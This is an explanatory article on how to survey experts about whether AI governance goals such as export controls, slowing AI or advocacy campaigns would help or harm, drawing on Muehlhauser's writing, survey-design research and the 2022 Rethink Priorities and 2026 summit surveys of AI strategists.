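# Surveys of expert opinion on whether AI governance interventions help or harm

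## Why experts are asked whether an AI policy goal would help or harm

Researchers survey experts on AI governance to find out whether they think a given policy goal, such as slowing AI development or limiting access to computing power, would make the world better or worse. AI governance covers the norms, laws, policies and institutions, in companies as well as governments, that shape how AI systems affect society. Experts who agree that advanced AI could be dangerous often disagree about whether a particular remedy would reduce the danger or increase it, and few surveys have covered this question directly.

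The aims in dispute are mostly *intermediate goals*, which are more specific than "reduce risk from AI" but broader than a single project. For example, "limit access to large amounts of computing power" is an intermediate goal, and paying a think tank to draft a bill on chip tracking is a project that might serve it. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* explained the idea to respondents with examples from global health, such as developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines and improving literacy in sub-Saharan Africa.

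In AI governance, people doubt the *sign* of a goal, meaning whether the net effect of reaching it would be good (positive) or bad (negative), whatever its size. Hardly anyone has this doubt about a cheaper malaria vaccine, where people argue instead about what it would cost and whether the laboratory can deliver it. *Sign uncertainty* means not knowing whether the sign is positive or negative. The term can describe one expert in doubt or a group of confident experts who contradict one another, and a survey has to distinguish the two.

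### A funder unsure what to fund

Luke Muehlhauser led the AI governance work of Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco funder that was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025 (*2025 Letter from the CEO*). In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), he wrote that it was difficult to know which intermediate goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from "transformative AI". He used the term for software with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution.

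He gave two examples. Tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might increase that risk by giving an advantage to developers in states with lower safety standards and a less cooperative approach to technology. Broadly accelerating AI development could make politics less zero-sum through faster economic growth, which would help countries manage the technology together. But it would also leave less time to develop, test and deploy the technical and political solutions needed to manage it safely.

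Both disputes are about likely effects rather than values, so two people who want the same outcome can still disagree. In the regulation example, they may disagree about how much AI development would move elsewhere and how much worse the practices there would be. In the acceleration example, they may disagree about how much safety work depends on calendar time. Muehlhauser said he had encountered sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other areas, including its grants to machine learning researchers for technical safety work.

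In 2020, the funder's expectations about how each goal would affect the eventual outcome were still changing, so it had no concrete list of goals to pursue. It funded research on which goals were worth having, training and institution building, and a few goals it had come to think would help, such as better methods for gaining high assurance that an advanced AI system is safe.

In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (posting as lukeprog, 2021) reported "very little consensus on which intermediate goals are net-positive to pursue". He said he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced longtermists in the field, who give great weight to effects on the far future. They disagreed even on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. He suspected that there was less agreement than a few years earlier,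 perhaps only because the field had more veterans and so more views. He also found agreement harder to reach than among longtermists working on pandemic preparedness.

This is testimony from one well-placed person. Muehlhauser did not list the people he had talked to, give a fixed set of questions, or report how many held each view. Readers can therefore learn from his account that the experts disagreed, but not which goals they disagreed about most or whether any goals had nearly everyone's support.

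### What a chance of harm costs

Muehlhauser worked through the cost of sign uncertainty with a made-up grant of $1 million. Suppose the grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value, the average result weighted by probability, is

(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose a different grant of the same size has the same 40% chance of producing 100 units, a 40% chance of doing nothing, and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is

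(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units,

or one unit for every $50,000. A large benefit is still twice as likely as a large harm, yet the grant is worth half as much.

Whether that matters depends on the funder's threshold, the least benefit per dollar it will accept. A funder willing to pay up to $40,000 for a unit of benefit would make the grant that might fail but can't do harm, and turn down the one that might backfire, even though both have positive expected value. Open Philanthropy was still working out its threshold for grants aimed at the long-run future, but Muehlhauser said that uncertainty about whether a goal would help or harm often lowered its value enough that Open Philanthropy didn't prioritise it.

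The calculation is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but it matters here because Coefficient Giving is unusually willing to accept failures that do no harm. Its *Hits-Based Giving* treats a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths as no more or less promising than one with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. It adds that the organisation's estimates probably run optimistic, which can be a practical reason to prefer the safer grant. The funder can accept a very high chance of wasting the money if the potential benefit is large enough, but it has to subtract any expected harm from the expected benefit.

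The expected value also depends on the size of the harm, which Muehlhauser set equal to the benefit for simplicity. If the harm in his example were doubled to 200 units and the probabilities stayed the same, the expected value would fall to zero. A philosophy paper he cited, Kokotajlo and Oprea's *Counterproductive Altruism*, suggests that such cases deserve attention. It argues that if the best attempts to do good are many times better than the average one, the worst may do many times more harm than those that are merely ineffective. So a funder needs to know how large an expert thinks the benefit and harm could be, as well as whether the expert thinks the goal is "probably good."

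### Feasibility, sign and priority

Discussions of AI policy often conflate three questions about a goal: whether it can be achieved (feasibility), whether achieving it would be good (sign), and whether pursuing it is the best use of the next dollar or the next year of someone's career (priority). A person can answer yes to any of these and no to the others.

Muehlhauser's later writing has a clear case of each. In April 2023, Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, listed a dozen policies that he had come to favour, among them licences for developing the most capable models and a register of advanced chips. He also explained why he had left other policies out:

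- He thought the world needed global regulation of AI, but had not seen a proposal for new international agreements or institutions that he expected to be both feasible and effective. His doubt was about feasibility.
- He had turned against subsidies for American chip manufacturing and public funding for AI research. A year earlier he had been weakly in favour; now he weakly expected them to do net harm, partly because they would probably bring advanced AI sooner. More analysis, he said, could flip him back. That is a doubt about sign.
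- He thought that some laws whose only effect was to slow AI down might be good for buying time. An example was a rule that the "fair use" exception in copyright does not cover training data for language models. But he had not made it a priority to look into them, since the policies on his list bought time and also reduced the dangers directly.

Respondents with any of these three views might answer "no" when asked "Should funders support this policy?", and a tally of the answers would make them seem to agree even though their views differ.

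The distinction also matters for action, because making a goal easier to reach helps only if the goal is good. If it is harmful, the people most skilled at reaching it will do the most damage. Trying to reach a goal also has effects of its own. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a badly run advocacy campaign that sets back the policy it was meant to promote. An expert can therefore consistently hold that a goal is good and that a particular campaign for it would be harmful.

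Even the sign of a policy's effect, whether it helps or harms, can depend on circumstances that nobody yet knows. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a 2025 guest post by Marsh for the forecasting group AI Futures, considers policies that strengthen the United States against China in a race to build advanced AI, such as export controls on chips. Marsh thought an agreement between the two countries to slow down would be far safer than a race. If Washington wants an agreement and Beijing is stalling, a stronger American position gives Beijing a reason to negotiate. If both governments are already close to wanting one, making the race less dangerous for the United States could shrink the range of terms both would accept and make an agreement less likely. Marsh called the result "significant sign-uncertainty" and reported that opinions on export controls varied within AI Futures. Experts asked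 about export controls have to guess which situation will hold, and those who accept all of Marsh's reasoning may still guess differently.

### Why turn to expert judgement

A funder of malaria programmes can compare deaths in villages that received bed nets with deaths in villages that did not. A funder of AI governance cannot compare stricter and looser export controls this way, because the outcome it cares about lies in the future and will happen only once. Research might narrow the uncertainty, but Muehlhauser found it hard to define projects that would do so, and few people were available to carry them out. Funders must still decide on grant applications in the meantime, since declining them all is also a decision.

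Other fields have faced this problem and developed a practice called expert elicitation. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many such exercises on climate and energy, defines it as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process". In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan insists that it is not a cheap alternative to doing the science. He thinks it is justified when a decision must be made before the science can be done. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* takes much the same view, describing formal elicitation as one of the only options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence.

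AI governance easily meets Morgan's condition about timing. It less clearly meets his condition that somebody must have predictive skill on the topic. Morgan warns that people can know a great deal about a subject and still be unable to forecast it, and that this is a greater concern the more the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. Predicting how the Chinese government would respond to a chip embargo raises this concern. Experts may well know the arguments on each side better than anyone else without being much better at predicting which side will turn out right.

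Muehlhauser never proposed letting experts decide by vote, and in a note to his 2021 post he said that Open Philanthropy did not need consensus before committing large amounts of time and money to a goal. But he thought consensus was probably correlated with clarity, and he took the lack of consensus in AI governance to reflect a real lack of clarity about questions that are hard to settle with evidence. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also says it does not require consensus, because compromise between many perspectives tends to filter out unusual ideas. In a later forum discussion, *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog wrote that even the funder's AI staff disagreed about which grants met its standard for funding, and that the funder had never made funding recommendations by majority vote.

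The link between consensus and clarity is plausible but assumed. A small field whose members read the same papers and work for the same few organisations could agree on something false. It could also stay divided over a question that one of its members has answered correctly. For a funder, learning which goals have serious opponents and what those opponents think would go wrong is more useful than counting the experts on each side.

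A commenter on the 2021 post with the username weeatquince, who had experience of helping governments make long-term decisions, doubted that anyone had seriously attempted this sort of policy research. A serious attempt, weeatquince wrote, should have left visible traces, such as lists of plausible intermediate goals, consensus-building exercises, scenario planning and tabletop exercises, but there were very few. People at several of the field's research organisations had told weeatquince that the work was not happening or was somebody else's job. The work also didn't seem especially hard to weeatquince, who suggested a goal that looked uncontroversial: making sure that the people with influence over AI are well equipped to make good decisions. Weeatquince said this goal led quickly to specific policies, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI software.

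Muehlhauser replied two days later. He agreed that little of this work was going on at any given time, but said that a fair amount had been done privately over the years, and that it had usually failed to persuade anyone not already sympathetic to its conclusions. He wrote that even the goal of a better-informed government lacked consensus, though in some cases people objected less because they thought it would do harm than because they thought it would not matter much.

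The two accounts are compatible. When private work persuades few people, outsiders have nothing to check and will reasonably conclude that nobody has tried. Publishing a list of goals and asking a defined group of people the same questions about each would partly answer both complaints. Rethink Priorities, a think tank commissioned by Open Philanthropy, did this in late 2022, citing Muehlhauser's two posts as evidence of the need.

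## Writing a question that measures help or harm

There are at least six ways to ask experts about an AI policy, and a "no" can mean something different in each. For example, Rethink Priorities asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals. An unfavourable answer could mean that the respondent doubted the goal was feasible, helpful or a priority.

| Question | What a "no" or a low rating can mean |
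|---|---|
| Should companies adopt this practice? | It would do harm; it would achieve nothing; nobody could carry it out; this is the wrong time for it |
| Would this measure reduce the risk? | It would have no effect; it would increase the risk |
| How would you feel about funding this? | The goal is harmful, useless or out of reach; it has enough money; other goals deserve the money more |
| Should this get more or fewer resources? | It has enough already; other work needs them more; it does harm |
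| Should AI progress be faster or slower? | Rejecting "slower" can mean that the present speed is best or that faster is better, but gives no view on any policy |
| Would this be positive or negative, ignoring opportunity cost? | It would do more harm than good |

Opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same money or time. The last of the six questions is the only one that asks directly whether an intervention helps or harms, because respondents set opportunity cost aside when they answer it.

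The word "should" leaves the most room for interpretation. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts how much they agreed with statements about "AGI labs", meaning companies that aim to build AI as capable as humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. One statement was "AGI labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models." Schuett and colleagues had not asked for reasons, so they could not tell whether the experts who were unenthusiastic about it thought it undesirable or merely infeasible.

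In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts whether they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce each of four kinds of risk, with "Not feasible" as a separate answer. They told respondents to assume that the law required the measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. But an expert who thought a measure would backfire and one who thought it would do nothing would both have ticked "disagree".

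Questions about resources measure whether respondents think additional resources would help, not whether they think the work so far has helped. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, asked "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?" Someone who thinks safety research has done enormous good but already has all the people it can use should answer "about the same".

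*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) came closer to asking about help or harm. It asked AI researchers which speed of global AI progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. A respondent who picks "somewhat slower" presumably thinks that would be better than the present speed. But the question included the instruction "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally", and few real policies would do that. A respondent who shares Muehlhauser's worry that regulation would favour less careful developers could choose "much slower" and still oppose tighter regulation.

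The answer scale can hide harm even when the question is clear. DeCastellarnau's (2017) review of research on answer scales, *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, distinguishes *bipolar* scales, which run from negative through neutral to positive, from *unipolar* scales, which run from zero to some maximum. A unipolar scale records only one side of a two-sided concept. Suppose five experts think a chip embargo would be very helpful (+2) and five think it would be very harmful (−2). On a bipolar scale, their average is 0 and the answers are widely split. If the researcher offers only a scale from 0 ("no effect") to 2 ("very effective"), the five critics have to tick 0. The average becomes 1, and the embargo looks moderately effective.

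*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) is a Delphi study of European AI governance, meaning a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see one another's answers and may revise their own. Panellists rated how probable it was that strong instruments of global AI governance would exist by the end of the decade, and separately how desirable that would be. An expert could therefore rate a treaty as highly desirable but very unlikely. However, a low desirability rating could still come from someone who thinks the treaty would be pointless rather than harmful.

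### What the wording has to settle

Two experts are answering the same question only if they picture the same action and judge it in the same way. The wording has to settle six things:

- Who acts. Schuett and colleagues asked whether companies should register large training runs with "an appropriate state actor", and suspected afterwards that respondents were unsure which state actor that would be.
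- How strongly they act. "Limit access to computing power" could mean a register of chip sales or a ban on new data centres.
- What the alternative is. An expert who expects a strict law next year may think a voluntary pledge harmful because it could delay the law. Another, who expects no law at all, may welcome the same pledge.
- Which outcome counts. Export controls might lower the chance of an AI catastrophe and raise the chance of a conflict between the United States and China.
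- Over what period. Schuett and colleagues gave no dates, and noted that some respondents may have read "should" as "now" and others as "as we approach AGI".
- How well the actors carry it out. The instruction from Uuk and colleagues to assume good execution settles this, but it also rules out any harm that comes from bungling. For some goals that is the harm people fear most.

### Rewriting a question about advocacy

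Two imaginary respondents, Ruth and Omar, rate the statement "Public advocacy for slower AI is good" from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They agree on all the facts. Both believe that a well-run national campaign would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, because it would win limits on the training of new models, and that a careless campaign would raise the chance by one point, because it would turn AI safety into a partisan cause. Both expect 40% of campaigns to go well and 60% to go badly.

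Ruth takes the statement to be about advocacy done properly, and agrees with it. Omar takes it to be about the advocacy that would really happen. He works out the expected benefit as

(0.4 × 1) + (0.6 × −1) = −0.2 percentage points,

and disagrees. The tally shows a dispute about strategy, although Ruth and Omar have none.

The first repair is to stop asking for agreement. DeCastellarnau found evidence that agree–disagree scales suffer from *acquiescence*, a tendency to agree whatever the statement is. Several studies in the review got better measurements from scales that name the thing itself, such as "How good or bad is your health?" instead of "Do you agree or disagree that your health is good?" The statement then becomes:

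> Would public advocacy for slower AI do more good or more harm?

Ruth and Omar would still disagree, because nobody has told them which advocacy to picture. The next version names the actor, the scale of the effort and the demand:

> Non-profit organisations in the United States spend $30 million a year on a public campaign for a federal cap on the computing power used to train any one AI model. Would the campaign do more good or more harm?

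This question is about the campaign, so a researcher who wants to know about the cap itself needs a second item that assumes it has become law. The version below adds the remaining conditions and more answer options.

> From 2027 to 2029, non-profit organisations in the United States spend $30 million a year on a public campaign for a federal cap on the computing power used to train any one AI model. They run it about as well as other national campaigns of that size, and the law may or may not pass. Compare this with a world in which nobody runs the campaign and the money goes to causes unrelated to AI. Judge the campaign only by its effect on the risk that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity before 2100.
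>
> 1. On balance, the campaign would be: very harmful (−2), somewhat harmful (−1), of no net effect (0), somewhat beneficial (+1), very beneficial (+2), I don't know (shown apart from the scale).
> 2. How likely is it that the campaign would do net harm? (0–100%)
> 3. If it did harm, by how many percentage points would it raise that risk? If it helped, by how many would it lower it? (For each: less than 0.1; 0.1 to 1; more than 1)
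> 4. What is the main reason for your answers?

Ruth and Omar now both tick "somewhat harmful", put the chance of net harm at 60%, choose the same sizes and mention partisanship. If Omar had put that chance at 20%, the researcher would have found a real disagreement about how campaigns usually turn out, and would know what to ask next.

Stipulating that the money goes to causes unrelated to AI tells respondents in concrete terms to ignore opportunity cost. The percentage in part 2 distinguishes an expert who is nearly sure of a small benefit from one who leans towards "beneficial" by 55 to 45. Part 3 adds the sizes needed to weigh harm against benefit and exposes inconsistent answers. Someone might tick "somewhat beneficial", give harm a 40% chance, and choose "more than 1" for the size of the harm but "less than 0.1" for the benefit. On those figures the expected effect is harmful, so either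 the tick or one of the estimates is wrong.

An item like this takes time to answer. Schuett and colleagues' survey, which had up to 50 short statements to rate, took respondents a median of 11 minutes in total. Uuk and colleagues asked for 108 ratings, covering 27 measures for each of four risks. Few experts would fill in the long item for 50 goals. A researcher could keep it for the few goals where people dispute whether the effect is helpful or harmful and use part 1 alone for the rest, or follow Grace and colleagues, who gave most questions to a random subset of respondents.

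### Words, numbers and the middle of the scale

Many respondents would rather write "likely" than "70%", but others can't be sure what probability they mean. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one person who takes "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, people put "very likely" at 84% on average, with wide variation both within and between studies. Printing a key beside the question doesn't help much. According to the EU food safety agency's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people's interpretations were only slightly more consistent with the UN climate panel's conversion table when they had the table in front of them.

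Numerical answers can also mislead. People round them, often to multiples of five, so the difference between 35% and 40% may mean nothing. Estimates of very small probabilities are much less reliable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. Graduates who saw example odds for other rare events gave far lower estimates.

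That is why part 3 of the advocacy item offers ranges instead of an empty box, though ranges also influence people, who read them as a hint about which answers are normal. Asking for the probability of catastrophe both with and without the policy is more exact, but harder for respondents.

The verbal scale in part 1 is still useful because people can answer it quickly and a reader can see the direction at a glance. Most of the studies DeCastellarnau reviewed found that scales are more reliable when every point has a label. Some found it better still to ask for the direction first and the strength afterwards, which a researcher could do here to get more than five points. The review also reports that some respondents are reluctant to choose the negative side of a bipolar scale, so part 1 may undercount the experts who expect harm. One study found unipolar scales somewhat more reliable, but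 a unipolar scale would miss those experts altogether.

The midpoint is harder to get right. An expert may choose it because they think the campaign would change nothing, because they think large benefits and harms would roughly cancel out, or because they have no idea. Only the last two reasons involve sign uncertainty, and each calls for different research.

Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle alternatives revisited*, tested how often people use the middle answer to avoid saying "don't know". They asked each of about 3,100 people in Britain one question, about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. They then asked anyone who chose "neither/nor" whether they held a view "right in the middle" or had no opinion. Between three quarters and nine tenths of them said they had no opinion, depending on the question. In a second survey, the researchers offered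 half the respondents an explicit "don't know", and just as many people chose "neither/nor" as before.

Those respondents were members of the public answering questions chosen for their obscurity, and AI strategists will have an opinion on AI policy far more often. But the hidden "don't knows" were more common among people who said they were interested in the subject. Sturgis and colleagues attributed this to embarrassment, and someone surveyed as an expert has more reason to be embarrassed about not knowing. Their remedy was a follow-up question. The advocacy item could use one too, asking anyone who ticks "no net effect" to choose between "little effect either way", "large effects that roughly cancel" and "I can't tell".

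*Support for authoritarianism and use of force*, a 2025 survey of Americans, left out the midpoint partly because a middle answer lets people settle for something acceptable without thinking hard. In a survey about whether an intervention helps or harms, omitting the midpoint would force experts who expect no effect to pick a side, and the researcher would then report a disagreement that the question had created.

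Methodologists also disagree about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Many argue that offering it produces less complete and less informative data, and DeCastellarnau found the evidence on data quality divided. The case for offering it is stronger than usual for help-or-harm questions, since the researcher is trying to find out who is uncertain. The option has to stay off the numerical scale, because coding it as 0 would count ignorance as neutrality. Schuett and colleagues left these answers out of their averages.

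### Order, framing and piloting

Grace and colleagues found that framing can greatly change even experts' answers. They asked half of their respondents how many years it would be before machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked the other half how likely this was within fixed numbers of years. The combined forecast was 17 years with the first wording and 34 with the second. When they asked about the automation of every *occupation* instead of every *task*, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116. They could not fully explain this gap. One possibility they raised is that respondents who got the occupation question had just been thinking about specific jobs, including truck driver and surgeon.

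Other changes hardly affected the answers, as when Grace and colleagues added research on bias to the examples in their definition of AI safety research. It is hard to predict which changes will matter, so researchers usually give different versions to random groups and compare the answers. For the advocacy item, half the respondents could estimate the chance of net harm and half the chance of net benefit. If the two averages add up to well over 100%, the wording is raising estimates of whichever outcome it names.

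The order of the answers is also worth randomising. The studies DeCastellarnau describes found that responses changed depending on whether a scale ran from positive to negative or the reverse, although the summary table in the same review lists label order as having no impact. *Support for authoritarianism and use of force* showed half its respondents the scale in one direction and half in the other, and shuffled the statements where possible.

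Randomising keeps a bias from pushing everyone the same way, but expert surveys are usually too small to measure the bias. With 50 respondents split into two groups of 25, and answers that have a standard deviation of one point, the group averages would have to differ by about

1.96 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.55 points

on the five-point scale before chance became an unlikely explanation. Smaller effects would go unnoticed.

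For a small survey, piloting is therefore more useful than a split sample. Grace and colleagues tested their new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students. In *The TRAPD approach as a method for questionnaire translation*, the researchers tested a German questionnaire on hospital patients. One patient objected to the middle answer, "undecided", because he said he had a clear opinion. Some patients used that answer when a statement was true of about half the staff, so the researchers relabelled it "partly", and the second round of testing went smoothly. An expert who is certain that a policy has large effects in both directions would object to "undecided" for the same reason.

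If a question isn't piloted enough, researchers may see signs that people misunderstood it only in the results. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade if inputs such as funding or researcher effort had been halved. They got many more answers of exactly 0% or 100% than they expected, and suspected that some people had misread the question.

To pilot the advocacy item, an interviewer could have a few experts answer it aloud. The interviewer should ask each expert to describe the campaign they have in mind, what happens if nobody runs it, and what would have to be true for them to move their answer one step along the scale. If two experts describe different campaigns, or give the same reasons but choose opposite sides of the scale, the wording needs another revision.

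## Choosing whom to ask, with two surveys of AI strategists

There is no register of AI policy experts to sample at random, so anyone running a survey has to choose whom to ask, and the people choosing usually work in the field themselves. For a 2022 survey of AI strategists, researchers wrote to people they judged knowledgeable, while for a similar survey in 2026, the organisers of a conference asked their own guests.

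### The 2022 survey of 53 goals

Michael Aird and Max Räuker ran the survey Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Rethink Priorities. In October and November 2022 they sent it to 229 people they had reason to believe were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 answered. Respondents rated the 53 intermediate goals and could suggest others. They also estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, said when they expected transformative AI, and described their *theory of victory*, the main high-level plan they would propose for humanity to manage such AI and get a lasting good outcome.

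Aird described the rating question from memory in a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*. Respondents had to imagine Open Philanthropy spending $5 million a year on a goal for at least five years, and say how excited or worried they would be on a scale from −3 to +3, with negative ratings for worry.

An answer of "worried" is fairly good evidence that a respondent expects damage, but a score near zero is as ambiguous as any other midpoint. Aird and Räuker also told respondents to assume that Open Philanthropy would do the work as sensibly as usual. Aird thought many of them would expect others to do a lot of harm by pursuing the same goals.

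On the podcast he named five goals that were among the best rated:

- better security and monitoring of very large clusters of AI chips around the world
- a stronger belief among people in the top AI companies in democracies that advanced AI poses massive threats
- more US or UK government spending on security features in AI chips
- better coordination between the top AI companies
- lower odds of conflict between great powers

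Funding for AI safety research, more caution about publishing AI results, and legal liability for harm done by AI products came somewhat lower, in roughly the top 15. Respondents disliked more US or UK government spending on general AI research and development. Aird said most of the unpopular goals either seemed irrelevant to existential risk or would speed up AI. Respondents also proposed their own goals, including independent organisations to audit AI companies and slower progress in AI capabilities.

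He reported that the ratings had a standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, of about 1.3 points, and called this "an okay amount of consensus". With that much spread, some respondents could still oppose a goal that was rated positively on average. If a goal averaged +1 and the answers followed a bell curve, about 12% of respondents would have chosen −1 or lower. Respondents also rated how likely more research or debate was to change their answer, and the average rating was near the middle of the scale.

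### What is public, and what has aged

Rethink Priorities announced the survey on 17 March 2023 but did not include the results. Readers had to request access to a folder and follow a policy on sharing its contents. Aird later said that he had approved every request, generally within 24 hours. On 24 July 2023 he opened the folder to anyone with the link, because his sense of the risks and benefits had changed and the folder had apparently reached its limit on the number of people with individual access. The sharing policy stayed in force.

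The full reasons for the policy are in the report that the policy covers. In public, Aird mentioned only that balance of risks and benefits. On the podcast he talked at length about "attention hazards", ideas that are already known but become more dangerous when more people notice them, such as how powerful advanced AI could make whoever builds it. That kind of worry would explain the caution, though he did not make the connection. Rethink Priorities' public pages don't include scores for individual goals or the respondents' numerical estimates of the risk, but Aird gave their median date for a 50% chance of transformative AI as about 2042.

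Almost everyone answered after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but before ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a large funder of the field. In a later comment, Rethink Priorities called the timing unfortunate, because those events had opened new opportunities for policy and a reader might now find odd omissions in the list. It also raised the possibility of a follow-up "in a year or two".

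Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the survey since. Open Philanthropy ran a narrower poll in 2023 about one funding decision. Some critics think a survey is the wrong tool for finding good goals. Two training programmes for newcomers to AI governance put the report on the 2022 results on their reading lists, so anyone who repeats the survey will be asking some people who learned the field from the earlier answers.

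People at Rethink Priorities also used the results in their work. In *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, Guest considered what would happen if governments suddenly became alarmed about AI. Guest noted that many of the measures respondents were excited about seemed hard to carry out quickly, which is a doubt about feasibility rather than about whether the measures would help or harm.

### How far 107 answers reach

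Aird estimated that only about 100 people worked professionally on AI governance out of concern for existential risk, with about 300 more on the technical side. He and Räuker invited people beyond the governance group, but their 107 respondents may still include a large part of it. Chance matters less in such a survey than in an opinion poll, where a thousand people represent millions. The larger risks are that the researchers define the field wrongly and that the people who don't reply think differently from those who do.

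The second risk has a limit that anyone can work out. Suppose 75 of the 107 respondents, or 70%, favoured some goal. If all 122 people who did not answer opposed it, support among everyone invited would be

75 / 229 ≈ 33%,

and if all of them favoured it, support would be

(75 + 122) / 229 ≈ 86%.

The truth is unlikely to be near either end. But Aird believed that respondents had each spent several hours on the survey, and people with that much time may differ from the rest. Busy officials and company staff could make up a smaller share of respondents than of the people invited. A researcher can check by comparing where the two groups work, or by sending two or three of the most important questions to everyone who didn't reply.

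Aird and Räuker also selected the goals. They left out most of the goals they thought were bad, and kept a few partly to tell people already pursuing them that the rest of the field was doubtful. They mostly left out forecasting and efforts to recruit and train more people, in part because recruiting and training seemed obviously valuable. The share of the 53 goals with a positive average would therefore be weak evidence about AI policies in general.

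The respondents also didn't form their opinions independently. Work on computing power stood out among the goals they favoured, and Aird's interviewer asked whether recent American legislation on chip manufacturing was part of the reason. Aird guessed that most of the enthusiasm predated the survey. Senior AI strategists were already calling this work valuable at a closed conference in September 2022, a month before the export controls, so the controls can't have started the enthusiasm. The conference may have spread it, though. If many attendees later filled in the survey, some of their agreement may come from having talked to each other.

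### The 2026 summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risks. Many AI strategists came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. In February 2026, the organisers surveyed the people due to attend that year's meeting. They published the answers of the 59 who consented, and acknowledged that asking for consent added to the bias from the guest list.

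The organisers asked whether the community working on existential risks should give each of several risks and fields more or fewer resources than it was giving them at the time. Answers ran from "much less" (−2) to "much more" (+2). AI-enabled human takeover, in which a small group uses AI to seize lasting power, had the highest average, at +0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted it to get more or much more. Work on making the long-run future better, beyond avoiding catastrophe, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, averaged −0.14.

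That last figure combines two groups that leaned in opposite directions. Respondents also gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, defined here as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those who said 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who gave a later year leaned clearly towards fewer.

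In a separate question, respondents chose up to three of 14 fields as most needing significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%. One respondent wanted a separate category for a slowdown or pause in AI development, and would have given it "much more".

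These results aren't directly comparable with those of 2022, when Aird had already found more enthusiasm than he expected for spreading concern inside companies and governments. The questions and respondents both differed, so the two surveys can't show whether support for advocacy has grown in the field or the 2026 guest list simply included more of its supporters.

### Why "fewer resources" is not "harmful"

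An average of −0.14 is weak evidence that respondents were against work on misaligned AI. The 59 answers add up to about −8, so the average would have been about zero if eight people had each answered one step higher on the scale. Even a much lower average would not show that anyone thought the work did harm.

Suppose an expert believes that misaligned AI is the world's gravest danger. The community spends 60 of every 100 dollars on it and 10 on AI-enabled human takeover, and the expert thinks 50 and 20 would be best. To be consistent, the expert should answer "less" for misaligned AI and "more" for human takeover, even though they would still give misaligned AI two and a half times as much money.

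Some respondents explained answers of this kind. One thought all the risks listed deserved far more support and rated them mainly by how neglected they were. Another wanted less spent on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it. Neither reason implies that the existing work does harm.

Jan, a commenter on the published results, pointed out that respondents had probably read the question in two ways. Some seemed to have asked for more of everything, while others had assumed a fixed budget and so had to give a few negative scores to offset their increases. Jan was not at all surprised by the score for misaligned AI, which the organisers had called perhaps the most surprising result for this audience.

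The question about fields gives somewhat better evidence about whether the guests think an intervention helps or harms, but only for the fields they chose. Someone who thought advocacy usually backfires would be unlikely to choose it as one of three fields to expand, so its high ranking suggests that many of the guests expect it to help. The 85% who didn't choose technical safety research may think it has enough money or staff, rather than that it does harm.

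### The argument over the guest list

Jan's main complaint was that the guests who answered the survey were heavily selected for agreement with the views common in effective altruism and in two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The organisers' reading list included widely read memos by some of the most prominent people in that circle, who argued for giving priority to the risk of AI-enabled human takeover. Jan argued that polling the guests afterwards and presenting the result as the view of leaders in AI safety would mostly amplify opinions that were already widely heard. Jan guessed that the circle represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

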